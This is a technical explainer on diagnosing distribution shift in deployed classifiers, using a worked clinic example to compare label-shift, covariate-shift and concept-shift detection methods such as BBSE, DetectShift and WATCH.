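An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Sometimes no amount of unlabelled data is enough to identify it.

### Two shifts with identical inputs

In the clinic's outbreak, the share of patients who are ill rises from 10% to 30%, and the share with the finding rises from 17% to 31%. Suppose instead that there is no outbreak, but doctors refer more people with the finding, as in the earlier example of covariate shift, until 31% of patients have it. As before, 8 in 17 patients with the finding are ill, and 2 in 83 patients without it are ill. The share of patients who are ill is therefore 0.31 × 8/17 + 0.69 × 2/83, or 16.3%.

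| | Before | Outbreak | More referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding, all flagged | 17% | 31% | 31% |
| Patients on scanner B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Illness rate estimated by BBSE | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| True illness rate | 10% | 30% | 16.3% |
| Illness rate among flagged patients | 47% | 77% | 47% |
| Model's accuracy | 89% | 87% | 82% |

The scanner is unrelated to the finding in both cases, so each possible input is as common in one case as in the other, and no test on unlabelled scans can tell the cases apart. Label-shift estimation gives an illness rate of 30% in both, which is nearly double the true rate when referrals caused the shift.

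In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on the target can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible q(y|x). Their example has two classes with overlapping normal distributions, where the same new inputs fit either shift. Their claim that every classifier has different error rates under the two shifts is too strong. Compared with the covariate shift, the label shift makes one class more likely at every input, so predictions of that class become more accurate and predictions of the other less accurate. With a suitable threshold, these effects cancel and the error rates are equal. The argument needs only one classifier whose error rates differ, and the clinic's model is one.

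The same paper introduces a method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on source data. The share of new examples above the threshold is the estimate of accuracy on the new data. On standard benchmarks, the method's estimation errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. But it would give the clinic the same estimate in both cases, although the true accuracies are 87% and 82%.

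Similar limits apply to other guarantees. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers models that output a set of possible labels, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate within every class. Without target labels, a useful guarantee of this kind requires an assumption that restricts q(y|x), such as covariate shift or label shift.

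### Data can refute label shift but not covariate shift

Under label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes. Any mixture of the clinic's ill and healthy patients has a finding rate between 10% and 80% and a scanner B share of 40%. If scanner B's share rises to 80%, no mixture fits, so label shift can't be the whole explanation. A finding rate of 85% would also rule out label shift alone, and BBSE would give an impossible illness rate of 107%.

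Covariate shift places no such restriction on the target inputs. Any distribution q(x) over inputs that the source contains can be combined with the source's p(y|x) to give a valid joint distribution. Tasche uses this construction to find a covariate shift that matches any given target inputs. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) accordingly lists covariate shift among the untestable assumptions. Even unlabelled scans from a new machine can't refute it, because the source doesn't define p(y|x) for those scans.

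Rejecting label shift doesn't show that covariate shift occurred, since both could have happened, or the inputs could have changed alongside a concept shift. Failing to reject label shift shows even less, especially when the inputs are simple. If the clinic recorded only the finding, any rate of that finding from 10% to 80% would fit some class mix. Predicted classes have the same weakness, because the equation μ = Cw always has a solution when the confusion matrix is invertible, so the only sign of a problem is a negative class ratio.

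Tasche gives an extreme example in which the label is a number on a continuous scale and the input has only two possible values. One of these values rises from about 16% of cases to 40%. An algorithm that assumes label shift matched the 40% almost perfectly from three different starting points, but each one led to a clearly different label distribution, and assuming covariate shift gave a fourth.

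Recording more features makes label shift easier to rule out. Suppose the clinic also records fever, which 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have, independently of the finding within each group. In the outbreak, the share of patients with fever rises from 34% to 49% among those with the finding, because more of them are ill. If doctors instead select patients on the finding alone, that share stays at 34%. No class mix can produce both a finding rate of 31% and a fever rate of 34% among patients with the finding, so the clinic could rule out a pure label shift.

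But a different covariate shift could still produce the same distribution of inputs as the outbreak. The outbreak multiplies the frequency of each input x by 0.78 + 2.22 × p(ill|x). If referrals rose with a patient's apparent risk in exactly this way, the two distributions would match no matter how many features the clinic recorded. A rough match is quite plausible, since doctors tend to refer people who look ill, though an exact one would be a coincidence.

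### Checking whether a new class mix is enough

Lipton and colleagues describe a test of the label shift assumption in an appendix. It first estimates the class ratios ŵ(y) with BBSE and weights each labelled source example by the ratio for its class. It then measures how far the weighted source sample still is from the target batch:

R = ‖(1/n) Σ_i ŵ(y_i) k(φ(x_i), ·) − (1/m) Σ_j k(φ(x′_j), ·)‖²

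Here k(φ(x), ·) is the function giving x's similarity to every other input, and each sum averages these functions over a sample. R is therefore the squared MMD between the target and a source with the new class mix. Under label shift, R should be no larger than the sampling error.

With the simple matching kernel used earlier and unlimited data, weighting reduces the squared MMD for the outbreak from 0.020 to zero. For the change of scanners, BBSE estimates no change in the class mix, so the weights have no effect and R stays at 0.230. For the extra referrals, R is zero, so the test wrongly accepts label shift.

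The appendix doesn't derive an exact threshold for R. An ordinary permutation test isn't suitable because it ignores the error in ŵ. One option is to draw many artificial batches with the estimated class mix from the labelled source data, repeat the whole calculation on each, and see how large R gets by chance.

A large R also doesn't mean that the estimated class mix is wrong. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) shows that the estimate needs only a weaker assumption, called weak prior shift. The score used for the estimate must keep its distribution within each class, but the rest of the input may change. If the outbreak and the change of scanners happen together, R is 0.183, but the model still flags 80% of ill and 10% of healthy patients. BBSE therefore correctly estimates that 30% of patients are ill.

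Vaz and colleagues also propose a test of the weaker assumption, but a test that uses only unlabelled target data can't confirm it. With the extra referrals, the model flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, which gives an overall flag rate of 31%. The overall rate would also be 31% if the model still flagged 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones but more people were ill.

### A procedure that names the shift

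Roschewitz and colleagues turn this kind of check into a procedure that classifies a shift as prevalence shift (their term for label shift), covariate shift or a mixture of the two. The procedure starts when their combined detector, Duo, detects a shift.

1. Estimate the new class frequencies from the model's predicted probabilities.
2. Resample the labelled reference set so that it has those frequencies.
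3. Compare image features again, using MMD. If the difference is no longer significant, report prevalence shift.
4. If it is still significant, compare predictions again, using BBSD. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

For the first step, they use a method by Wen and colleagues (2024), which looks for class ratios w that satisfy

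p(i) = (1/m) Σ_x p(i|x) / Σ_j w_j p(j|x)

for every class i, where the outer sum runs over the m target images. Under label shift, the denominator equals q(x)/p(x), so dividing by it turns an average over the target back into an average over the source. The right ratios therefore return the old class frequencies. The ratio has to be w = q(y)/p(y), although one formula in the paper has it upside down.

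The procedure did well in simulations, in which a shift that Duo missed also counted as an error:

| Simulated shift | Target images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% on average |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% on average |
| Scanner or site | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% on average |
| Share of women, chest X-rays | 500 | over 90% at all but one level of shift |
| Prevalence together with sex, scanner or site | 1,000 | 85% on average |

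The average for mixed shifts was 100% on retinal photographs from different sites but 75% for a change of sex and prevalence in PadChest, one of the two X-ray collections. For pure prevalence shifts, 95% may be close to the maximum, because the repeated MMD test, if it uses α = 0.05, will still find a difference in about 5% of batches after a perfect adjustment.

The procedure also reports a prevalence shift when the repeated test lacks power. Suppose an outbreak coincides with a small rise in scanner B's share, from 40% to 45%. With 250 patients, even a test on the scanner share alone would detect the rise only about 37% of the time, so in most batches the procedure would report a pure prevalence shift.

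More data would not prevent the other mistakes in this table, which shows what the procedure would report at the clinic with very large batches:

| Change at the clinic | Estimated illness rate | True illness rate | Reported shift | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 30% | 30% | Prevalence | Yes |
| Scanner B, 40% to 80% | 10% | 10% | Covariate | Yes |
| Outbreak and scanner change | 30% | 30% | Mixed | Yes |
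| Referrals, finding 17% to 31% | 30% | 16.3% | Prevalence | No, covariate |
| Referrals and scanner change | 30% | 16.3% | Mixed | No, covariate |
| Software update, finding in 15% of healthy patients | 16% | 10% | Prevalence | No, neither |

The procedure mislabels a covariate shift as a prevalence shift when the new inputs resemble a new mix of the old classes. This is most likely when the shift makes signs of the disease more or less common. The simulations didn't include such a shift, because they changed only the patients' sex, the scanner or the site. The high accuracy was therefore measured only on covariate shifts that look very different from a change in prevalence.

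The last step can also miss an outbreak. If a new scanner changes the model's probabilities in a way that no class mix can reproduce, the predictions will still differ after resampling. The procedure will then report only covariate shift, even if the illness rate has tripled.

Roschewitz and colleagues also note that the procedure cannot tell a change of patients from a change of equipment. They suggest adding records such as age and scanner model. These records would quickly show that the clinic had changed scanners, but not that doctors had changed how they choose whom to refer.

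### Causal and anticausal prediction

If the data fit both shifts, knowing how the data arose may favour one. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism that produces an effect from its cause is independent of how common each cause is, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

In causal prediction, a model predicts an effect from its cause. The mechanism is p(y|x), so if the inputs change, covariate shift is the natural assumption. For example, DNA sequences differ between species, but the cellular machinery that splices genes may work in much the same way. In anticausal prediction, a model infers a cause from its effect. A digit classifier, for instance, sees an image and infers which digit the writer intended. The mechanism is p(x|y), because the intention produces the image, so if some digits become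 more common, label shift is the natural assumption.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) suggests finding the causal direction by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph could not change the result of a skin biopsy, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. It could change a doctor's rating of the photograph as benign, suspicious or malignant, so predicting the rating is causal. Which shift to assume therefore depends on where the labels come from, even when the photographs are the same. The direction is unclear in some cases, such as radiology reports, where the radiologist describes an image but may also have seen the patient's blood tests.

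By this criterion, one of the pneumonia tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues used is causal, because radiologists assigned the labels by looking for pneumonia-like opacities in the X-rays. The experiment still kept p(x|y) fixed by resampling by label. In a real hospital, the causal argument would give no reason to expect p(x|y) to stay fixed.

An operator who knows the causal direction of a task still doesn't know which part of the process has changed. In an anticausal task, a disease may become more common, which is label shift, or it may begin to look different, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. In a causal task, the population may change, which is covariate shift, or the annotators may adopt new rules, which is concept shift. In either kind of task, a new scanner may also change the images.

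The clinic's extra referrals are a covariate shift because doctors chose the new patients by the finding. The causal direction alone would suggest label shift, since illness causes the finding and the task is therefore anticausal. Castro and colleagues treat such selection separately from the causal direction. Selecting people by their images preserves p(y|x), while selecting them by their disease preserves p(x|y). In their example, patients are selected by appearance, because they have a biopsy only if a skin lesion looks suspicious. An operator should therefore also ask how the new patients came to be in the data, and calling the referring doctors might be faster than running a statistical test.

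Hidden common causes are a further problem. Schölkopf and colleagues assume there are none, and Lipton and colleagues warn that if an unobserved variable affects both x and y, neither the label shift nor the covariate shift assumption holds exactly. Age, for instance, can affect both the risk of a disease and how healthy tissue looks. The inputs may also include both causes of the label, such as smoking, and effects of it, such as a cough.

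A real change of site can involve all of these shifts at once, and then no single assumption describes it. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke University on images from Emory University and a software company, iCAD. They found all five of Castro's types of shift relevant. At Duke, 36 of the 78 test images showed malignant masses, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and almost all at iCAD. Most of Duke's images came from GE machines and all of Emory's from Hologic machines. The patients' ages also differed, as did the way radiologists had labelled the edges of the masses.

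Stronger assumptions can sometimes replace outside knowledge. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch a case in which the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, and only the cause or the noise has changed. The Fourier transform of the effect's distribution is then the product of two transforms, one for the function of the cause and one for the noise. If this product has zeros, someone who knows which transform each zero comes from can tell what changed by checking which zeros remain in the new data. This works without new labels, but few people would know whether an X-ray, for example, is a fixed function of the diagnosis plus simple noise.

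### When both shifts happen together

Factorizable joint shift, the combination of a label shift and a covariate shift mentioned earlier, has the form

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = a(x) b(y)

Tasche notes that unlabelled inputs generally don't determine the two factors. The clinic shows how much they leave open. Suppose the illness rate in the area changes first, and doctors then select patients by the finding until 31% of those at the clinic have it:

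| Illness rate before selection | Finding before selection | Finding after selection | Illness rate at the clinic | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 31% | 10.0% | 77% |
| 10% | 17% | 31% | 16.3% | 82% |
| 20% | 24% | 31% | 24.3% | 86% |
| 30% | 31% | 31% | 30.0% | 87% |
| 50% | 45% | 31% | 40.1% | 84% |

Every row has the same inputs. In the first row, the illness rate at the clinic is unchanged, although the disease has become half as common in the area. Varying the first column can produce any illness rate at the clinic between 0 and 100%.

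Tasche therefore studies a further condition, b(y) = q(y)/p(y). In the table, this means that the selection step doesn't change the illness rate. Only the row with 30% meets this condition, and it gives the same answer as label-shift estimation. The condition also gives the right answer when an outbreak coincides with the change of scanners, because changing scanners doesn't change the illness rate. It gives the wrong answer for the extra referrals, which do change that rate.

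Other conditions can also make a mixed shift identifiable. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) restricts the change in the inputs to a chosen family of functions. It also requires every class to occur in the target and the class distributions to be linearly independent. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the labels and a few features shift, and that the distribution of the other features given these stays the same. This could help a clinic that records fever if doctors select only on the finding, but not if the scanner is the only other feature, because the scanner contains no information about illness.

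### What the wrong remedy does

Suppose the clinic immediately treats patients whose chance of illness is above 60% and orders another test for anyone else with the finding. Correcting for label shift raises the chance for a patient with the finding from 47% to 77%, so the clinic immediately treats the 31 of every 100 patients who have it. In the outbreak, the correction is right, and 24 of the 31 are ill. If the real cause is more referrals, the correction is wrong, and about 16 of the 31 are healthy.

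The opposite mistake is to treat the outbreak as a covariate shift. Importance weighting then gives more weight to earlier patients with the finding, but 47% of those patients were ill, so a retrained model still estimates a 47% chance of illness. The clinic treats nobody immediately, and 24 ill patients out of every 100 patients have to wait for another test.

Some remedies for new scanners transform the images or their features until the new distribution looks like the old one. Castro and colleagues warn that such methods can be harmful when prevalence changes, as it does in an outbreak. If the alignment worked perfectly at the clinic, the model would flag 17% of patients again. With 30% of patients ill, it would miss at least 13 ill people in every 100 patients, more than twice the 6 it misses without alignment.

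## What a sample of labels makes visible

When the clinic's flag rate rises from 17% to 31%, its unlabelled scans fit both an outbreak, with 30% of patients ill, and doctors referring more people with the finding, with 16.3% ill. Diagnosing a random sample of the new patients would show which had happened. Telling the two rates apart takes about 65 diagnoses, by the sample-size formula used earlier. The clinic would expect about 20 of those patients to be ill in an outbreak and about 11 if only referrals had changed.

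The two explanations differ most among flagged patients, 77% of whom are ill in the outbreak and 47% after the extra referrals. If the clinic diagnosed only flagged patients, about 20 diagnoses would be enough. It could also check the results as they arrive and stop early. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives ln A / kl(r, τ) as the approximate number of labels such a sequential test needs. Here r is the true rate, τ is the highest rate the null hypothesis allows, kl is the KL divergence between yes-or-no outcomes with those two rates, and A sets how strict the test is. With A = 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm in a single test of this kind to 5%, detecting the outbreak takes an average of about 51 diagnoses of randomly chosen patients.

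These numbers are small because the clinic only has to choose between two explanations. An operator who hasn't narrowed down the possible explanations has to test each part of the joint distribution separately for changes.

### The five tests of DetectShift

DetectShift, from Polo and colleagues, needs labelled examples from both source and target. It tests five null hypotheses, which state respectively that p(x, y), p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) have not changed.

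1. Pool the source and target examples, tag each with its origin, and split the pool at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Train classifiers to predict the tag from x and y together, from x alone and from y alone. When the labels are classes, simple counts can replace the last classifier.
3. Turn each classifier's output into a density ratio, and average the ratio's logarithm over the target examples in the test set. This estimates KL(X,Y), KL(X) and KL(Y).
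4. Subtract KL(Y) from KL(X,Y) to get KL(X|Y), and KL(X) from KL(X,Y) to get KL(Y|X).

For x and y together, the density ratio is

q(x, y)/p(x, y) ≈ (n_source/n_target) × P(target|x, y)/P(source|x, y)

where the n's count the training examples from each dataset. If the datasets are the same size and the classifier gives an example a 75% chance of coming from the target, the ratio is 3.

DetectShift then computes a p-value for each estimate by comparing it with estimates from altered data. For p(x, y), p(x) and p(y), it uses the permutation test described earlier. For p(x|y), it shuffles the source and target tags only within each class. Ill patients swap tags with other ill patients, and healthy patients with other healthy patients, so each dataset keeps its class mix and a change in that mix alone can't make the test report a shift.

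Shuffling within groups doesn't work for p(y|x) if hardly any two inputs are alike. DetectShift instead fits a model of p(y|x) to the labelled training data, replaces every target label in the test set with a random draw from this model, and recomputes the statistic.

The first four tests keep their false-alarm rates at or below α, though the test of p(x|y) does so only if the labels are discrete. The false-alarm rate of the test of p(y|x) can exceed α by up to the total variation distance between the fitted and true joint distributions of the target labels in the test set, so small errors add up over a large batch. Suppose the clinic's fitted model gives patients with the finding a 50% chance of illness when the true chance is 47%. With 100 target patients, of whom 17 have the finding, the bound allows a false-alarm rate of about 15% at α = 0.05. With 1,000 patients, it allows about 35%.

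### What the pattern of results means

With enough data, the five tests should give these results:

| Shift | Inputs and labels together | Inputs | Labels | Inputs, given the label | Labels, given the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Changed | Changed, unless classes cancel | Changed | Unchanged | Changed |
| Covariate shift | Changed | Changed | Changed or not | Usually changed | Unchanged |
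| Pure concept shift | Changed | Unchanged | Changed or not | Usually changed | Changed |
| Outbreak and new scanner together | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |

If all five tests detect a change, the shift is either a mixture or a concept shift in which the input distribution also changed, and the test results can't distinguish the two.

Concluding that only one kind of shift has occurred depends on at least one test finding no change, but a test can also find no change because it has too few labels. After the extra referrals, the finding appears in 20% of healthy patients instead of 10%, so p(x|y) has changed. Detecting that change takes diagnoses for about 92 healthy patients, or for about 110 patients chosen at random. With fewer, the clinic could easily detect a change in the inputs but none within the classes, and wrongly conclude that the shift was a label shift.

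Polo and colleagues checked the pattern on artificial data with two classes and three features. They changed the class mix and the features within each class separately, using training and test sets of 2,500 examples and 100 repetitions per setting. Each test fired about 5% of the time when the part it tests had not changed, and close to 100% of the time after large changes. DetectShift also detected changes in p(x|y) and p(y|x) better than existing methods. In the p(y|x) comparison, however, Polo and colleagues supplied the true conditional distribution, which an operator would have to estimate.

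They also created label shifts in two sets of photographs and in Amazon food reviews with five possible ratings. Each experiment used 30,000 examples, a tenth of them for testing. In the largest shift, the share of a class that went to the source rose steadily from 30% for the first class to 70% for the last. For all but the smallest shifts, DetectShift found changes in every distribution except p(x|y), which is the correct pattern for label shift. The older methods missed the change in p(y|x).

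In another experiment, the source was MNIST and the target was a mixture of MNIST and USPS, another set of handwritten digits, with the USPS share rising to 50%. DetectShift found changes in the inputs, both overall and within classes, but none in p(y) or p(y|x). This is the pattern of covariate shift, so Polo and colleagues applied importance weighting, and the reweighted classifier made better predictions. Each test set had only about 310 images, so the tests that found no change are weak evidence on their own, but the better predictions are a useful second check.

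The method is harder to use when inputs are complex and target labels are few. Polo and colleagues suggest first training a domain classifier on plentiful unlabelled inputs and then using its score in place of x. This keeps false alarms under control but can hide a pure concept shift. If the inputs haven't changed, the score carries no information, and the tests can detect only changes in the overall class frequencies. They would miss a new guideline that made one group of patients more likely to count as ill and another less likely, if the overall rate stayed the same.

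### Betting against the old distribution

DetectShift compares two fixed batches, but labels often arrive one at a time. WATCH (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a monitoring system that updates its evidence with every new label. It scores how strange each new example looks, for instance by the model's error on it, and computes the share p of earlier examples with higher scores. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

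An imaginary gambler then bets against that, starting with a stake of 1 and multiplying it each time by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and must be chosen before p is known. Choosing −1 is a bet on strange examples. A p of 0.25 then multiplies the stake by 1.25, and 21 such values in a row would multiply it by more than 100. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Practical versions spread the stake over several strategies.

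WATCH runs two of these gamblers. One sees only the inputs, and the other scores inputs and labels together. When the inputs-only gambler has won enough, WATCH estimates q(x)/p(x) and begins to weight earlier examples by it. From then on, the other gambler tests whether p(y|x) is unchanged and the weights are accurate. WATCH assigns a cause as follows:

| Gambler on inputs alone | Gambler on inputs and labels | Reported cause |
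|---|---|---|
| Wins | Does not win | Mild covariate shift, no alarm |
| Wins | Wins | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct |
| Does not win | Wins | Concept shift |

In tests on medical spending data, WATCH adapted to a mild covariate shift without raising an alarm, while the unweighted version raised one. On average over 200 runs, WATCH also assigned the right cause to an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift.

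Prinster and colleagues originally claimed that the weighted p-values are independent under any null hypothesis, as long as the weights are right. They later corrected the theorem to also require that each new observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. They give a counterexample to the original version with three observations, in which a gambler can expect to gain 8.3% on a bet even though the null hypothesis is true. The covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests meets the new condition, so the correction does not affect their experiments.

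Another gap matters more in practice. Once WATCH starts weighting, it compares every new example with the same stored set, so the p-values are no longer independent. Prinster and colleagues say the theorem then applies directly only to the first weighted p-value. The guarantee would hold for later ones if the operator drew a new comparison set each time or the stored set were large enough to match the source distribution exactly.

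### What the rule would report in an outbreak

The rule has no category for label shift, so its output in an outbreak has to be inferred. The finding becomes more common, and the inputs-only gambler eventually wins. WATCH then gives more weight to earlier patients with the finding, but the illness rate among them stays at 47%, compared with 77% among new patients with the finding. The other gambler should therefore win too, and WATCH would report an extreme covariate shift.

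If the gambler who sees labels won first, WATCH would report a concept shift instead. That outcome is likely when a disease barely shows in the inputs, as in the earlier epidemic with one faint feature. p(y|x) would in fact have changed, but WATCH wouldn't show that the new class mix explained the whole change.

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) proposes a pair of gamblers that can recognize label shift. The within-class gambler compares each new example only with earlier examples of the same class, so a new class mix gives it no advantage. The class gambler sees only a score for each class. In a pure label shift, only the class gambler should win. Vovk calls any change in p(x|y) concept shift, so an alarm from the within-class gambler can also mean a covariate shift.

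On the 9,298 USPS digits in their original order, the within-class gambler multiplied its stake by about 10 billion, mostly over the last 2,007 images, which had been a separate test set. The class gambler multiplied its stake by more than 10¹⁸. Both the mix of digits and their appearance had therefore changed. Adding the within-class gambler to WATCH would let it distinguish an outbreak from a change in how ill patients look, at least for models that predict classes.

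### Tracking the error rate directly

An operator who only wants to know whether the model has become worse doesn't need to identify the type of shift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) compute an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate in the source and a lower one in the target. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The target bound stays valid however often the operator checks it. In their simulations, recomputing an ordinary confidence bound as data arrived soon pushed the false-alarm rate above the intended 10%.

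With enough representative labels, this method detects any shift that raises the error rate beyond the tolerance, including a pure concept shift. It does not flag visible but harmless changes. Using a tolerance of 10 percentage points, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on images that were blurred, had zigzag lines drawn over them, or had the digits moved. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the least serious to a person.

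The method doesn't identify the shift, because different shifts can produce the same error rate. Proving harm can also take many more labels than choosing between two explanations. The extra referrals raise the clinic's error rate from 11% to 18%. Detecting any rise takes about 140 random diagnoses, with the old rate known and a one-sided test. Showing that the rise exceeds a tolerance of 5 points takes about 2,000, because 18% is close to the limit of 16%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the delay before an alarm shrinks as the harm grows. The clinic can also calculate its new accuracy from the 65 diagnoses it uses to choose between its two explanations, provided one of those explanations is right.

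How quickly an alarm sounds also depends on what the monitor averages. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tracks the average error since monitoring began, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do when the target distribution may keep changing. If the clinic had diagnosed 1,000 patients before the referrals changed, it would need about 2,400 more before the average error rate itself passed 16%. Starting a new test at every time step keeps the earlier patients from diluting the average, but it takes more computing time.

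Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with these methods on concept shifts in three datasets. The table shows the average number of examples before an alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit | WATCH, at least 20,000 examples between false alarms on average | Error tracking, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
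| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was over three times as fast as error tracking under the stricter limit, but the two were nearly equal on two of the datasets under the looser one. WATCH can react to any change in the distribution of its scores, including an improvement, while error tracking responds only to evidence of more errors.

Even with labels, a monitor can raise alarms for expected changes. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that an animal classifier may predictably do worse at night, so an error monitor can raise an alarm every evening.

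### Late labels and labels for flagged cases only

All these calculations assume the labelled cases are a random sample. If the selection isn't random, it can look like a shift.

Selecting cases by their inputs looks like a covariate shift, because it preserves p(y|x). If the clinic diagnosed only flagged patients, 47% of the labels would be "ill" even if nothing had changed, compared with 10% in the source. The clinic can still compare the illness rate among flagged patients with the old rate for the same group, so 20 such diagnoses can distinguish an outbreak from extra referrals. But the clinic can't learn about illnesses the model misses.

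The cautious model from earlier detects only 40% of ill patients, and its accuracy falls from 92% to 81% in the outbreak. But the share of flagged patients who are ill rises from 69% to 90%, because illness is more common and false positives are rarer. A clinic that checked only flagged patients would think the model had improved.

Cao proves that when labels come only from certain inputs, an operator can show that the error rate exceeds a limit only if the errors on those inputs, as a share of all cases, exceed it. With a limit of 13% for the cautious model, errors on flagged patients would have to exceed 13% of all patients, but in the outbreak they make up 1.4%. Diagnosing a random tenth of the unflagged patients as well, and counting each of them ten times, would give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

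Late labels cause the opposite distortion if some classes are labeled sooner than others. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will go to hospital within 90 days. An admission is known at once, but a non-admission is certain only after 90 days, so every label available after 30 days is an admission. If the delay depends only on the class, this selection preserves p(x|y) and looks like a label shift. Including patients only after the full 90 days, whatever their outcome, avoids the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts such delayed batches, but its alarms then reflect the model's performance three months earlier.

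Infrequent labelling adds another delay. If an operator labels one case in every hundred, a change just after a label goes unchecked for 99 cases. Cao suggests labelling intensively when the inputs change, but basing alarms only on the labels. A separate labelling schedule based on past labels covers concept shifts that leave the inputs unchanged. However, a harmless change in the inputs can make the system request nearly every label. In Cao's study of a model that predicts income, the average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from those in California by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

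### The Veterans Health Administration's risk score

Some things can remain unclear even when every label eventually arrives, as a study of American veterans shows. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a model that the Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalization or death within 90 days. They recalculated its December scores for more than 5 million veterans in each year from 2016 to 2020 and followed the outcomes into the next year. The model marks the top 10% of scores as high risk.

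Among high-risk patients, the share who went to hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues measured two possible causes separately. The outcome fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The inputs also changed, mostly during the pandemic, and 19 passed the study's threshold, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and laboratory results.

The lower outcome rate alone could explain most of the decline. If the model had kept its 2016 true-positive and false-positive rates, as it would at a fixed threshold under a pure label shift, the lower outcome rate would have reduced 18.3% to about 14.9%. Retraining the model without the shifted inputs didn't reduce the drift, which weakens the study's conclusion that those inputs contributed to it.

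But this agreement doesn't prove that label shift occurred. The model's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, close to the outcome rate in 2016 but well above it in 2020. Under covariate shift, the average prediction and the outcome rate would have stayed close if the model's probabilities were right for every kind of patient. So p(y|x) probably changed. The pandemic may have kept people out of hospital who would normally have been admitted, which would be a concept shift. Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A test of p(x|y) on the same records could show whether a new outcome rate was enough to explain the change.

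A monitor that counted high-risk patients would have missed all of this, because the model always marks the top 10% as high-risk, whatever kind of shift occurs.
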